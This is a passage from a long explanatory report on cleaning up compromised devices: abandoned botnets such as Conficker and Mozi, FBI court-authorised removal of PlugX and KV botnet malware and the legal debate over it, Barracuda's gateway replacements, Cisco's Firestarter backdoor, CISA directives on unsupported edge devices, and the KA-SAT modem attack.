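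By 2011 Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national programmes to deal with infected computers. These typically collected data on infections, passed it to internet providers so the providers could warn customers, and offered help through a website or call centre. Germany's centre reported many visitors and completed cleanups.

Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with programmes cleaned up Conficker faster than others. The difference between the two groups had a p-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as large about half the time. With so few programmes to compare, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, though a large one should have been visible.

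The researchers considered some innocent explanations. The infected machines might have been in company networks, which the programmes mostly did not cover, but in almost all of these countries most of them were on home internet connections. The programmes might have left Conficker out, but participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had sent the Conficker data to providers. Staff at the German centre pointed out that much of Germany's response to Conficker came before the centre opened. Providers may also have received the data but not acted on it because the worm no longer had an operator.

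This fits the Dutch quarantine trial, in which emails about Mirai had no measurable effect but cutting off the connection worked. Two North American providers told the Delft researchers that they had notified customers about Conficker themselves. Some customers repeatedly ignored the messages, and others cleaned their computers but soon had them reinfected. However, both providers had limited the peak of infections fairly well, so the notices may have helped.

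Digital development and software piracy mattered much more to the size of the outbreak. A country's score on a digital development index and its piracy rate together explained 78% of the variation in peak infections, after adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy, other things being equal. People with pirated copies often switched off automatic updates for fear that an update would disable Windows. The link between piracy and infections is only a correlation, but it supports the researchers' advice to install security updates by default, even on unlicensed copies.

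### Mozi, a botnet without a centre

Conficker's authors needed at least one working web address to reach infected machines until they enabled the machines to contact each other directly, which Mozi's could do from the start. Mozi infects routers, video recorders and similar devices through weak passwords and old security flaws. The Record's *Mozi botnet authors arrested in China* (2021) cites figures from Netlab, the research arm of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360. By Netlab's count, Mozi peaked at 160,000 infected systems a day in September 2020 and had infected more than 1.5 million devices in total, over half of them in China.

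Mozi is a peer-to-peer botnet, so infected devices pass instructions to one another instead of getting them from a command server. They find each other through the public network that BitTorrent users use to share files. Each device keeps a list of up to 128 others and asks them for more contacts. About one time in three, a device answers such a request with its configuration file, which contains the operators' instructions. Like Conficker, Mozi checks for a valid signature before accepting instructions. Each infected device also stores a copy of the malware and sends it to new victims, so the botnet has no download server for the police to seize.

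Mozi survives a restart, and on some routers it also blocks the kind of remote repair that had rescued Deutsche Telekom's customers from Mirai. Microsoft's *How to proactively defend against Mozi IoT botnet* (2021) reports that Mozi disables the remote-management system on certain Huawei and ZTE models, so the provider, like the owner, loses control of the router. Mozi can also send people using an infected router to false websites.

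Chinese police arrested Mozi's authors in 2021 and released few details. 360 Netlab's *The Mostly Dead Mozi and Its’ Lingering Bots*, published that August, predicted that the botnet would gradually shrink but might survive for a long time, since infected devices could go on infecting others. Böck and colleagues found an average of about 17,000 infected devices a day from July 2022 to February 2023, far below the peak, although the counting methods differ. Over those eight months, the number fell by an average of only 1.3 devices a day.

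### The kill switch

Mozi's activity dropped abruptly in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. WeLiveSecurity's *Who killed Mozi?* reports that on 27 September, researchers at the security company ESET found someone had sent the botnet a message eight times, telling devices to download an update. The update stopped Mozi, replaced its file, shut down some of each device's services and blocked several routes for remote access.

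The sender had signed the message with the right private key. Anyone with that key could send an uninstall command through the botnet itself, even though Mozi had no central server from which the authorities could send one, as The Record had pointed out in 2021. ESET suggests the sender was either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced the creators to cooperate. Nobody has publicly established which it was.

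The kill switch replaced Mozi without returning the devices to their owners. It came from an unknown source and installed itself in the same places as Mozi so that it, too, would survive a restart. Owners received no notice that either program had ever been on their devices. The replacement was still a clear improvement for everyone else, because it did not attack other machines.

### Mozi in 2025

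Many people regarded the kill switch as the end of Mozi. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie* (2026), found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025. They combined four methods:

- They set up just over 2,000 internet addresses that accepted incoming connections and recorded what the caller tried to do. Mozi sends its attack as soon as a connection opens, without checking what kind of device has answered, so this was enough to identify it.
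- They monitored tens of thousands of other addresses that recorded traffic without replying.
- For about four months, they asked infected devices for their lists of contacts and followed those lists to find more.
- They downloaded and compared copies of the malware, including 413 samples of Mozi.

The infected devices were still trying to spread the malware. The contact lists included 172,706 hosts that had never attacked the researchers' responding addresses, but 96.5% of these had sent traffic to the larger set of silent addresses. Mozi accounted for about 81% of the sources that tried to exploit software flaws at the responding addresses, but only 3% of the traffic.

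Nobody appeared to be running Mozi. The researchers found five variants of the malware and five configuration files in circulation, and no new ones appeared during the study. The two most common configurations set devices to report to a web address that no longer worked. Most of the flaws Mozi exploited had been public for years.

The daily total is about a quarter lower than in 2022–23, though the counting methods again differ. Mohammed and colleagues started measuring in March 2025, so their data cannot show how far the botnet fell after the kill switch. The machines still infected may never have received the kill switch message, or Mozi may have shrunk much further and then grown back.

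### Why it has not died out

The researchers' main explanation is that the supply of vulnerable devices has not run out. Owners leave old devices unpatched, and people connect more old devices as others disappear. The best example is Pakistan, where infections began rising around 3 September 2025, mostly on one provider's network, which went from 4 infected sources to 1,014. Attacks aimed at an old Netgear router became dominant on the networks where infections grew. Since the malware had not changed, the researchers suspect that a batch of outdated devices had come online.

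They checked whether a change in address sharing could have created a false increase and found no sign that it had. But they did not identify the devices, so the explanation remains a plausible guess, though it also fits the stable total that Böck and colleagues observed. They traced one earlier jump in India to a block of addresses new to their data, and suspected that the provider had made vulnerable devices reachable from the internet.

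The second part of the explanation is how the botnet stays connected. Each infected device keeps a list of contacts and drops those that don't reply, so a device that stays online for a long time ends up on many lists. The study found 710 such "supernodes", 83 of which were active throughout the measurement period. Of all the devices in the network, 71% had listed at least one of those 83. Removing them could make it much harder for devices to find one another, but would probably do less to stop the infection spreading, because each device carries its own copy of the malware and searches for victims by itself.

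The median infection in the study lasted only about ten hours. Some of these short infections may have ended because owners cleaned their devices, but the data cannot separate cleanups from restarts. The researchers tracked devices by the identification number that Mozi assigns. Böck and colleagues had already pointed out that a device gets a new number whenever it restarts, and that Mozi then starts up again. A router that someone switches off every night would therefore look like a new short infection each day.

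The total is also uncertain. The true number is probably higher, because some infected devices do not send attacks or cannot be reached through the contact lists, and others share an address. The conclusion that Mozi is still alive does not depend on the exact figure.

### Is an infection without an operator harmless?

Internet providers have some reason to ignore abandoned infections. Contacting customers costs money, and a machine that receives no commands does not join attacks on banks or websites. Mozi may also keep other intruders out, because it closes some of the entry points it used. Over eight months, Böck and colleagues found only 611 possible cases of Mozi and a rival botnet, Hajime, taking over a device from each other. But the two mostly exploit different flaws, so few takeovers would be expected anyway.

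Conficker offers better evidence on whether these machines are safe to leave alone. Asghari and colleagues compared its sinkhole records with those of GameOver Zeus, a botnet that criminals used to steal banking passwords. Over six weeks at the end of 2014, about 284,000 addresses, or 15% of the GameOver Zeus total, appeared in both sets. Address changes can inflate or reduce this figure, and a day-by-day comparison found an overlap of 6%. That is still high, since independent lists of malicious addresses usually overlap by less than 1%.

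This does not prove that Conficker let GameOver Zeus in, because an owner who never installs updates is likely to catch both. But Conficker had switched off the updates and security software that might have prevented the second infection, so it is hard to call Conficker harmless to the owner. Only about 2% of the Conficker addresses appeared on the GameOver Zeus list. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's materials, tells network operators to treat any remaining Conficker infection as "the tip of the iceberg".

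Mozi harms others more directly, because each infected device keeps attacking new ones. Someone could also take control of the botnet again, since whoever holds the signing key can still send instructions that the devices will accept, as the kill switch demonstrated. Conficker's first two versions would likewise accept a signed file from any of the day's addresses, so defenders have to keep blocking those addresses as long as infected machines check them for instructions. Asghari and colleagues recommend long-term funding for sinkholes because cleanup takes years and providers need the data to act.

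Internet providers could remove much of what is left. In 2022–23, ten of them had 82% of Mozi's infections on their networks, according to Böck and colleagues. One of the ten may already have removed many of its infections. Its network had held as many as 4,671 infected devices, but the number collapsed on 7 December 2022. The researchers suspect that the provider quarantined its customers or patched routers that it still controlled. The roughly 20 Hajime infections on the same network were unaffected, which suggests that someone targeted Mozi specifically.

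## Police removing malware from other people's machines

PlugX was another worm that its operators had abandoned, but unlike Conficker, it accepted commands without verifying who sent them. In 2024 French police and the FBI began sending it a command to delete itself from thousands of computers. The owners had not asked for help, and most did not know their computers were infected.

### A botnet for $7

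PlugX is a spying program for Windows that Chinese state-linked groups have used for more than 15 years. The version in this case dates from about 2020. The Chinese government paid the hacking group Mustang Panda to develop it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* (January 2025). This version let the group browse, copy and delete files on an infected computer.

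This version of PlugX spread on USB sticks. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) explains that it moved the owner's files into a hidden folder and left a shortcut in their place. Opening the shortcut showed the files as usual but also copied PlugX onto the computer, where it survived restarts and infected the next stick plugged in. The malware could also copy files onto a stick to get them out of computers with no internet connection.

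Every copy of this version contacted the same internet address, written into its code, to get commands. In September 2023 Aimé and Meslay, who worked for the French security company Sekoia, found that no server was responding at that address and took it over for $7. They had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record, but the address received about 1,000 requests every second.

Over six months, 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries contacted the sinkhole. As with Mirai and Conficker, that total was inflated because computers' IP addresses change. The 90,000 to 100,000 addresses seen each day are a better guide to the botnet's size. Anyone else with $7 could have taken over the sinkhole's address and used it to steal or delete files on the infected computers. Aimé and Meslay say the same cheap method has worked on other botnets.

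### The self-delete command

The PlugX worm had a built-in command to delete itself. A single reply from the server could remove the worm and the settings that restarted it. The command did not clean infected USB sticks, so an owner who opened one later could reinfect the computer.

Aimé and Meslay also wrote a small program to clean any infected USB stick that was plugged in and return the owner's files to their original place. They called this method "very intrusive" because it rearranged folders and erased the material PlugX had collected. Most participating countries chose the simpler command.

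Sekoia let national authorities decide whether to remove the malware and built a website where they could select networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 showed interest in removing the malware and ten went ahead, under the supervision of French prosecutors and police. The campaign sent 59,475 cleaning messages to 5,539 IP addresses, about 11 per address, perhaps because several computers shared an address or because infected USB sticks kept bringing the worm back.

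The Justice Department says the operation removed PlugX from "approximately 4,258 U.S.-based computers and networks". Some headlines, such as TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*, mentioned only computers. However, the FBI tracked its progress by counting internet addresses, according to its *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the last of its warrants, in December 2024. The number of machines could therefore be higher than 4,258 if some shared an address, or lower if some were infected more than once.

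The agent also reported that at least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, more than ten times the number of computers cleaned. Much of the gap is probably due to computers changing IP addresses and being counted more than once, but the FBI still believed in December 2024 that many US computers had PlugX. The American part of the operation ended when the FBI's last warrant expired on 3 January 2025.

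### The KV botnet and its unsupported routers

Volt Typhoon, another Chinese state-sponsored group, used other people's routers to hide the origin of its break-ins at American communications, energy, transport and water companies. Traffic from a small office's router near the target attracts less suspicion than traffic from China. US officials believed the group was preparing to disrupt these companies in a future crisis.

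The group's relays included the KV botnet, a network of infected routers in homes and small offices. The FBI found hundreds of these routers in the United States. Nearly all were Cisco and NetGear models that the manufacturers no longer supported, so the owners had no patch to install.

Restarting a router removed the KV malware. Owners had no reason to do it, though, because they didn't know about the infection, and some routers run for months without a restart. A restarted router could also catch the malware again. In the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, dated 6 December 2023, an agent asked a Texas court for permission to do two things at once:

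- send the botnet's own delete command to the infected US routers
- change settings on those routers to block contact with the rest of the botnet and make reinfection harder

The FBI had tested the delete command on every Cisco and NetGear model it had found in the botnet. It promised not to install software or collect the contents of communications, and said it would leave other malware alone.

The protection was deliberately temporary. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, which announced the operation in January 2024, explained that owners could undo it by restarting the router. This made the FBI's intervention easier to defend in court, but an owner who restarted the router for another reason would leave it as exposed as before. The FBI could remove the malware but could not supply the security updates that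 Cisco and NetGear no longer made, so the department urged owners to replace the routers.

### JDY, the part that grew back

The KV botnet had a sister network called JDY, which searched the internet for vulnerable systems. According to *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*, a June 2026 report by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network operator Lumen, KV became largely defunct after the lab exposed it and the US government acted. The lab also reports that JDY shrank to about 650 devices in January 2024, then grew to more than 1,500.

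JDY once consisted only of two Cisco router models, but it now includes devices from at least seven makers, including the camera maker Hikvision. Most of the devices are in the United States, and most of the addresses they scan belong to the US military and associated organisations. When a new flaw in equipment from the security company Fortinet became public, JDY immediately increased its scans for that equipment.

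JDY's growth shows that removing malware from a few hundred machines barely reduces the number of machines available to hijack, although nobody has shown that routers the FBI cleaned ended up in JDY. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, describes a cycle in which the United States finds and disrupts these networks and China rebuilds them, but he still thinks disrupting them is worthwhile.

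Shortly before Uren wrote, the Justice Department had acted against two more Chinese systems, QScan and QTRouter. Both depended on fixed web addresses, which the department could seize with a court order. Seizing the addresses cut off the operators without sending commands to anyone's device but, like a sinkhole, left the devices vulnerable.

### How a search warrant became a cleaning permit

Until 2016, an American judge could generally issue a warrant to search a computer only if the computer was in the judge's district. Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, traces the change to this rule to an investigation of Playpen, a website for child abuse images. The FBI took over the site and used malware to identify visitors across the country. Several courts ruled that the judge had no power to authorize searches outside the district, and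 the Justice Department lobbied for a new rule. The digital rights group EFF opposed the new rule, arguing that Congress should not expand the government's power to hack computers without setting limits on it.

The amended rule, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, also covers botnets. The FBI's argument for using it has three steps:

1. Installing malware without permission counts as damage, because US law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity of a system.
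2. If the damaged computers are in five or more districts, one judge can authorise a remote search of all of them.
3. The malware is evidence of a crime and a tool for committing it, so the FBI may seize it. It does this by deleting it.

In the KV case the FBI went further and treated the routers themselves as tools of crime. It cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision, *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily*, for the principle that police can search an innocent person's property if they have good reason to expect evidence there. Each warrant covered only 14 days, so the FBI needed nine for PlugX and four for KV.

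Owners learned about these operations afterwards, if at all. The rule requires officers to make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, but a judge can allow a delay. The FBI asked to delay notice for up to 60 days in the KV case and, in its last PlugX application, until 11 January 2025. It argued both times that early publicity would let the hackers change their malware. The argument was less convincing for PlugX, because Aimé and Meslay had described the takeover and the delete command at a public conference four months before the first warrant.

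The FBI contacted KV owners directly if their details were public. It asked internet providers to notify the other KV owners and the PlugX owners, and also relied on announcements on government websites. Many owners may never have learned of the operations, since emailed notices did little in the Dutch quarantine trial. An owner who missed the PlugX notice would not know to check old USB sticks, or that someone might have copied files from the computer.

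### Should the police act without asking?

Asking owners to remove malware themselves can clear many infections, but not all. In 2011 the FBI gave internet providers the addresses of computers infected with a botnet called Coreflood, and the providers told their customers and offered tools to remove the malware. Infections in the United States fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000, according to Edgar, but that was still a large botnet.

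In 2021 the FBI deleted malware from hundreds of email servers under a warrant, without waiting for the owners to do it. Chinese hackers had broken into as many as 60,000 servers running Microsoft Exchange and installed the malware, small programs that let them return. Microsoft issued a patch, but weeks later many organisations had not removed the programs, and the FBI thought most of them never would.

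Just Security's *We're From the Government, We're Here to Help* (2021) defends that operation by comparing the programs to bombs planted on private property across several states. It argues that nobody would expect the police to wait for each landowner's permission to remove them, especially if the landowners couldn't find the bombs. The essay proposes tests for future operations, including how precisely the government can identify the malware, whether removal could harm anything else and whether there is time to ask owners first.

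The bomb comparison suits the KV botnet because Volt Typhoon was using those routers against other people, and an owner's inaction put a water company at risk. PlugX, by contrast, mainly threatened the owner's files, although it could spread to other people's computers. By the time the FBI acted, French police also had access to the server, so an attacker could no longer simply buy the address. The remaining case for deletion was that somebody would otherwise have to keep guarding the address, as with Conficker. Aimé and Meslay also warned that anyone who could intercept the computers' traffic could command them without owning the address.

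Edgar accepts that these operations did good but objects to using criminal warrants to authorize them. The judge decides whether there is probable cause after hearing only from the government, and has no duty to ask whether the operation will work or what could go wrong. The government also has no plan to prosecute the targets, who are victims. Schwarz, a former privacy officer at the US National Counterterrorism Center, was harsher about the Exchange operation. In *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice*, he argued that its legal basis was questionable and that the ends did not justify the means.

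So far there is little sign that these operations have caused damage. Edgar found no apparent negative consequences, and outside experts checked the FBI's method in the Exchange case. But most of the evidence comes from the government's own tests, and owners who never heard that the FBI had sent commands to their router would have no reason to blame the FBI if the router later failed. Edgar wants courts to be able to get independent technical advice before an operation, and wants the government to audit each operation and report any mistakes to the court.

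He worries more about the precedent. If the government can delete code because it is a tool of crime, it could use the same reasoning against file-sharing programs, or against encrypted messaging if Congress ever outlawed it. None of the operations here went that far, but the FBI has become willing to make longer-lasting changes. In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* announced an operation on TP-Link routers in more than 23 states. Russian military intelligence had altered the routers' settings to send some users to counterfeit websites and steal their passwords. The FBI collected evidence from the routers, restored the settings and blocked the Russians' way back in. Owners could reverse the FBI's changes with a factory reset or through the router's settings page, whereas a restart had been enough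 to undo the KV changes.

Edgar proposes a dedicated law that would allow malware removal only from hijacked devices, and only if voluntary methods had failed and the operation left the device's normal functions and the owner's data alone. The PlugX and KV operations would probably have met most of those conditions. The PlugX operation meets the condition on voluntary methods less clearly, because the FBI described the computers' owners as typically unaware of the infection and deleted the malware before asking providers to tell them.

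### Vigilantes

Private individuals had tried the same thing without warrants. *AntibIoTic* (De Donno, Dragoni and colleagues, 2017) compares three programs that broke into insecure home devices, supposedly for everyone's good. Linux.Wifatch and Hajime were designed to keep other malware out and notified owners that their devices were insecure. This protection disappeared when the device restarted, as the FBI's did on the KV routers.

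BrickerBot was far more destructive. It usually tried to secure a device without harming it, but if that failed, it overwrote the device's storage with random data, which often bricked the device and forced the owner to buy another. This did protect third parties, since a bricked camera cannot attack anyone, but it destroyed the owner's property. Preventing harm to others is therefore not enough to justify an intervention. The police operations are easier to defend because they spared the owner's property, a judge approved them, and owners know whom to complain to. Nobody has publicly identified who sent Mozi's kill switch, so the owners of devices that received it don't know whom to complain to.

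De Donno and colleagues disapproved of BrickerBot but thought a less harmful worm could work. Their program would break into vulnerable devices, remove malware and notify the owner. If the owner did nothing, it would change the password or update the firmware itself, and it would break in again if a restart removed it. They acknowledged that this would be illegal in several countries and that owners would have to trust whoever ran it. To earn that trust, they mainly proposed publishing the source code. But an owner who missed the notice could find that the old password no longer worked, and would have no easy way to tell the helpful worm from a hostile one.

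## The Barracuda email gateways that had to be replaced

The FBI removed PlugX and the KV malware with delete commands that the hackers had built in. Barracuda Networks, a California security company, had no such command when spies broke into its customers' email gateways, although it could install software on those gateways remotely. In May 2023 it sent out a patch the day after it found the flaw, but some of the spies kept their access. It then told affected customers to replace the hardware.

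### How the break-in unfolded

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway is an edge device, meaning it sits between a private network and the internet. It checks an organisation's incoming and outgoing email for malware, and the attackers exploited a flaw in that check. They sent emails with specially made attachments, and the gateway ran their commands while examining the files, whether or not anyone opened the emails.

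Barracuda hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability*, Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) report Mandiant's findings and date the first of these emails to 10 October 2022. The attackers probably made the messages look like ordinary spam so that filters would catch them or analysts would not look closely. Being caught by the filter did not stop the attack, because the filter itself was the target.

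Mandiant calls the group UNC4841 and has high confidence that it was spying for China. Almost a third of the affected organisations Mandiant identified were government agencies. The group searched stored mail on some gateways for particular people, including well-known academics in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

The attackers had more than seven months before anyone noticed. The accounts by Larsen and colleagues and Krebs on Security (2023) give this order of events for the following three weeks:

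- 18 May: Barracuda hires Mandiant after reports of unusual traffic from its gateways.
- 19 May: Barracuda identifies the flaw.
- 20 May: It sends a patch to all gateways.
- 21 May: It begins sending further software to remove the attackers. Within a day or so, UNC4841 changes its malware to defeat it.
- 22 to 24 May: UNC4841 works intensively on victims in at least 16 countries. Barracuda announces the flaw on 23 May.
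- 31 May: Barracuda issues guidance to replace compromised gateways.
- 6 June: It repeats the advice more forcefully, telling customers to replace affected gateways "regardless of patch version level".

By 8 June Barracuda had found signs of a break-in on about 5% of active gateways. *CVE-2023-2868* (2023), an analysis by the security company Rapid7, counted roughly 11,000 gateways on the internet, which would put the number affected at about 550. This estimate is rough because the count may include other Barracuda products.

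### Why the patch was not enough

The patch appears to have fixed the flaw. Cybersecurity Dive reported that August that Barracuda and Mandiant had seen no successful exploitation of the flaw after 20 May. But in the title of an alert listed in Tenable's *CVE-2023-2868*, the FBI said that suspected Chinese hackers "continue to globally exploit" it. The FBI also recommended replacing the gateways.

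Fixing the flaw did not remove attackers who were already inside, because the programs they had installed on the gateways did not need the flaw to keep working. The attackers had set these programs to start automatically through a startup script, hourly and daily scheduled jobs, and a module that loaded into the core of the operating system.

The software that Barracuda sent on 21 May was meant to remove the malware, but a removal tool works only on malware it can recognise. UNC4841 altered seven components of its main backdoor and at least two of another, renamed some files and added more ways to survive a restart. Barracuda sent further patches based on the traces it knew about. It still saw malware at work on some gateways and gave this as its reason for replacing them, according to the company statement in TechTarget's *Barracuda* (2023).

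Mandiant first saw another backdoor, Depthcharge, on 30 May. Its second report, which TechTarget quotes, found that UNC4841 quickly installed Depthcharge on selected targets after Barracuda recommended replacing the gateways. Barracuda could hardly warn thousands of customers without alerting the spies too, and Mandiant concluded that the group had "anticipated and was prepared for remediation efforts".

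### Why owners could not check their own gateways

Barracuda displayed a notice on the control page of each gateway where it had found signs of malware. The company said it had no reason to believe that anyone had broken into gateways that showed no notice. Although a notice was strong evidence of a break-in, customers could rely less on its absence, because the attackers could alter what a gateway reported.

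Larsen and colleagues found a rootkit, which is malware that hides other malware. When an administrator asked for a list of running programs, the rootkit left out any whose name began with "Bar". The attackers had named their main backdoor BarracudaMailService, so it did not appear on the list. Even without the rootkit, the name would have looked legitimate. The attackers also changed the dates on some of their files to make them less conspicuous.

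Any check that runs on a device relies on the device's software. If an intruder can change that software, a clean result may mean that there is no malware, or that the malware has edited the result. A second scanner on the same gateway would not show which is true, because it would get its information from the same operating system.

Evidence from outside the gateway is more reliable. Other machines on the network may have logged its connections to the attackers' servers. Most of the physical models had two removable drives, so an investigator could copy one and examine it on a separate computer. Ordinary customers had less evidence to work with. Barracuda and Mandiant published digital fingerprints of the malware files, but Rapid7 pointed out that these might be of little use to anyone without direct access to the gateway's operating system.

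### How deep the malware went

The advice to throw away hardware led some experts to conclude that the malware was too deep in the device for any software to remove. Caitlin Condon of Rapid7 called the change of advice "fairly stunning" and wrote that it implied the malware would survive even a complete wipe of the device. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, told Krebs on Security that the malware had probably corrupted the gateway's firmware beyond repair.

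Both were reasoning from Barracuda's advice, and the evidence Mandiant published a week later does not confirm their conclusion. Every method of persistence that Larsen and colleagues describe used files in the operating system, which a full wipe and reinstallation should remove. They report nothing hidden in the firmware. They may have missed something, especially on the most valuable targets, but Barracuda's decision makes sense even if the firmware was clean. The company knew its removal tools were failing against an opponent who adapted within a day. Sending out clean machines was probably quicker and safer than guiding each customer through a reinstallation that might leave something behind.

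Barracuda apparently could not reliably clean the gateways while they were in use, but nobody has publicly shown that cleaning them was impossible.

### Cisco firewalls in 2025 and 2026

Cisco firewalls had a similar problem. On 25 September 2025, CISA's emergency directive *ED 25-03* (2025) ordered US federal agencies to find and deal with possible break-ins on Cisco devices. Cisco issued patches that month for two flaws that state-sponsored hackers were using.

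According to CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls*, attackers installed a backdoor called Firestarter on one agency's firewall before the agency patched it, and the patches did not remove the backdoor. In March 2026 the attackers used Firestarter to reinstall a second program, which gave them access to the device's settings, passwords and encryption keys. According to Security Affairs' *CISA reports persistent FIRESTARTER backdoor on Cisco ASA device in federal network*, they did not need to exploit the flaws again. CISA discovered Firestarter when it noticed suspicious connections while monitoring the agency's network.

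Cisco Talos, the company's threat research team, worked out how the backdoor survived a restart:

1. The firewall tells its running programs to shut down.
2. Firestarter detects this, saves a copy of itself and adds the copy to the list of programs that run at startup.
3. The firewall starts again and runs the copy.
4. Firestarter restores the original list and deletes the saved copy, which leaves little for an investigator to find.

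Pulling out the power cable removes Firestarter, because it gets no signal to save itself. An administrator who restarted the firewall properly would have preserved Firestarter.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says the attackers put this mechanism in the base operating system beneath the firewall software, where it survived an upgrade to the patched version. Cisco has since released software that addresses it. If owners suspect a break-in, Cisco strongly recommends reimaging the device, which means erasing its software and installing a clean copy. Unlike Barracuda's customers, these owners could keep their hardware.

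CISA (2026) published its analysis of Firestarter with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on 23 April, along with an updated emergency directive. Federal agencies had until the next day to submit copies of their firewalls' memory, which let specialists look for the malware on other computers. A broader directive in June requires agencies, for some flaws, to check a system for signs of a break-in as well as patch it, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. That requirement addresses a problem in both the Barracuda and the Cisco cases, which is that patching alone can leave an intruder in the system.

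### Devices past their end of support

Barracuda and Cisco were still issuing patches, but the routers in the KV botnet had passed the end of support, so their owners received none. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet written with the FBI and the British centre, notes that makers also stop monitoring such devices for defects. A device may keep working for years afterwards, but any new flaw found in it stays unpatched.

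On 5 February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, ordering federal civilian agencies to remove such devices from the edges of their networks. The background section, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CISA releases directive on edge device risk mitigation*, calls the threat to agencies "substantial and constant". It also cites a government policy that already directed agencies to phase out unsupported systems "as rapidly as possible". The directive adds deadlines, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy sets out in detail.

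| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update unsupported software to a supported version if one exists and the update would not harm critical work |
| 5 May 2026 | Report which devices on CISA's list they have |
| 5 February 2027 | Remove devices on the list whose support has ended by then, and list all other edge devices that are unsupported or will be within a year |
| August 2027 | Remove all remaining unsupported edge devices |
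| February 2028 | Have a permanent process for finding such devices and removing them before support ends |

The directive does not cover operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery such as pumps and turbines. It also leaves out cloud services bought through the government's approved marketplace. CISA urges everyone else to follow the same approach, but its list of devices is not public, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*. A school or small company has to look up each maker's support dates itself.

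CISA has little power to enforce the deadlines. Nick Andersen, its executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that CISA would work with the White House budget office to monitor progress, but he named no way to force an agency to comply, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The best public evidence on how well agencies are likely to carry out the new directive comes from an older rule that required them to list their networked devices by September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, checked 22 agencies two years after that deadline. Fifteen had made a list, 11 were keeping it up to date and 10 had recorded all the required details. Only seven had done all three. The others cited technical problems, limited resources and competing priorities. The two rules cover different sets of devices, but the results are still a bad sign for the new directive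 because an agency can't remove a router it doesn't know it has.

Even full compliance would not have prevented the Barracuda or Firestarter break-ins, because the attackers entered supported devices through flaws the makers had not yet patched. Removing old equipment mainly prevents losses like the KV case, where the flaw is known but the maker will never fix it.

### Does replacement count as getting control back?

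Replacing the gateway restored control in the sense that the customer again had a working email filter, controlled by its own staff rather than by spies. It did so more completely than another round of patches would have. But the customer could not recover the original machine, and success depended on a supplier that could provide a clean substitute and was willing to pay for it.

Two days after the notice of 6 June, TechTarget reported that Barracuda had not explained how replacement would work or who would pay. Barracuda's standard warranty covered hardware defects for one year and software for 90 days. The company then announced that affected customers would get new gateways free.

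Customers still had to do much of the work. Stolen passwords would keep working after a gateway was replaced, so customers had to change their credentials. Rapid7's list included any that connected the gateway to the organisation's staff directory and file servers, as well as the private certificates that prove a server's identity. Customers also had to search their networks for signs of intrusion going back to October 2022. Rapid7 had not seen the attackers move from a gateway to other machines, but Larsen and colleagues had. In one network, the attackers used the gateway to scan more than 50 sections over nine days. Replacing the gateway also could not undo the theft of email that the spies had already copied.

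The new gateway also left one of the four powers about the same as before the attack. The owner still saw mostly what the device reported about itself and depended on Barracuda to notice if something was wrong.

Federal agencies will have to pay for most of the replacements that the 2026 directive requires. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects major spending over the two years and says agencies with a lot of old technology will have to replace whole systems. These agencies at least have public budgets and time to plan. Households and small offices like those with the KV routers have to buy their own replacements, and some users with infected devices in the Japanese survey could not afford one.

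For organisations that cannot replace a device immediately, the CISA fact sheet recommends installing the last supported version of its software. That version fixes only the flaws the maker knew about when it stopped issuing updates. An owner who cannot afford a new router can then disconnect the old one or keep using it without further fixes from its maker.

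## Modems disabled in bulk in 2022 and 2023

In February 2022 and October 2023, large numbers of modems and routers stopped working and needed replacing. Each time, the devices were all on one company's network. Barracuda, by contrast, replaced gateways that still worked because it could not be sure the spies were gone.

Internet providers can usually manage customers' devices remotely to change settings and install updates without sending a technician. In 2022 attackers used this remote access to disable modems that relied on the KA-SAT satellite. Nobody has publicly shown how the routers failed in 2023, though an attack is the most likely explanation.

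### The attack on KA-SAT

KA-SAT provides broadband across Europe. The American company Viasat bought the satellite in 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, still ran the ground network for home customers. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of customers' modems dropped off that network. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how it happened:

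1. The attacker got in through a badly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets authorised staff reach a private network from outside.
2. The attacker then moved to the part of the network that staff used to manage the service.
3. From there, the attacker sent management commands to a large number of home modems at once.
4. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' permanent memory, and the modems could no longer connect.

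These were legitimate commands of the kind the network's own staff could send. Viasat found no sign that the attacker had altered the modems' firmware or used the normal update process.

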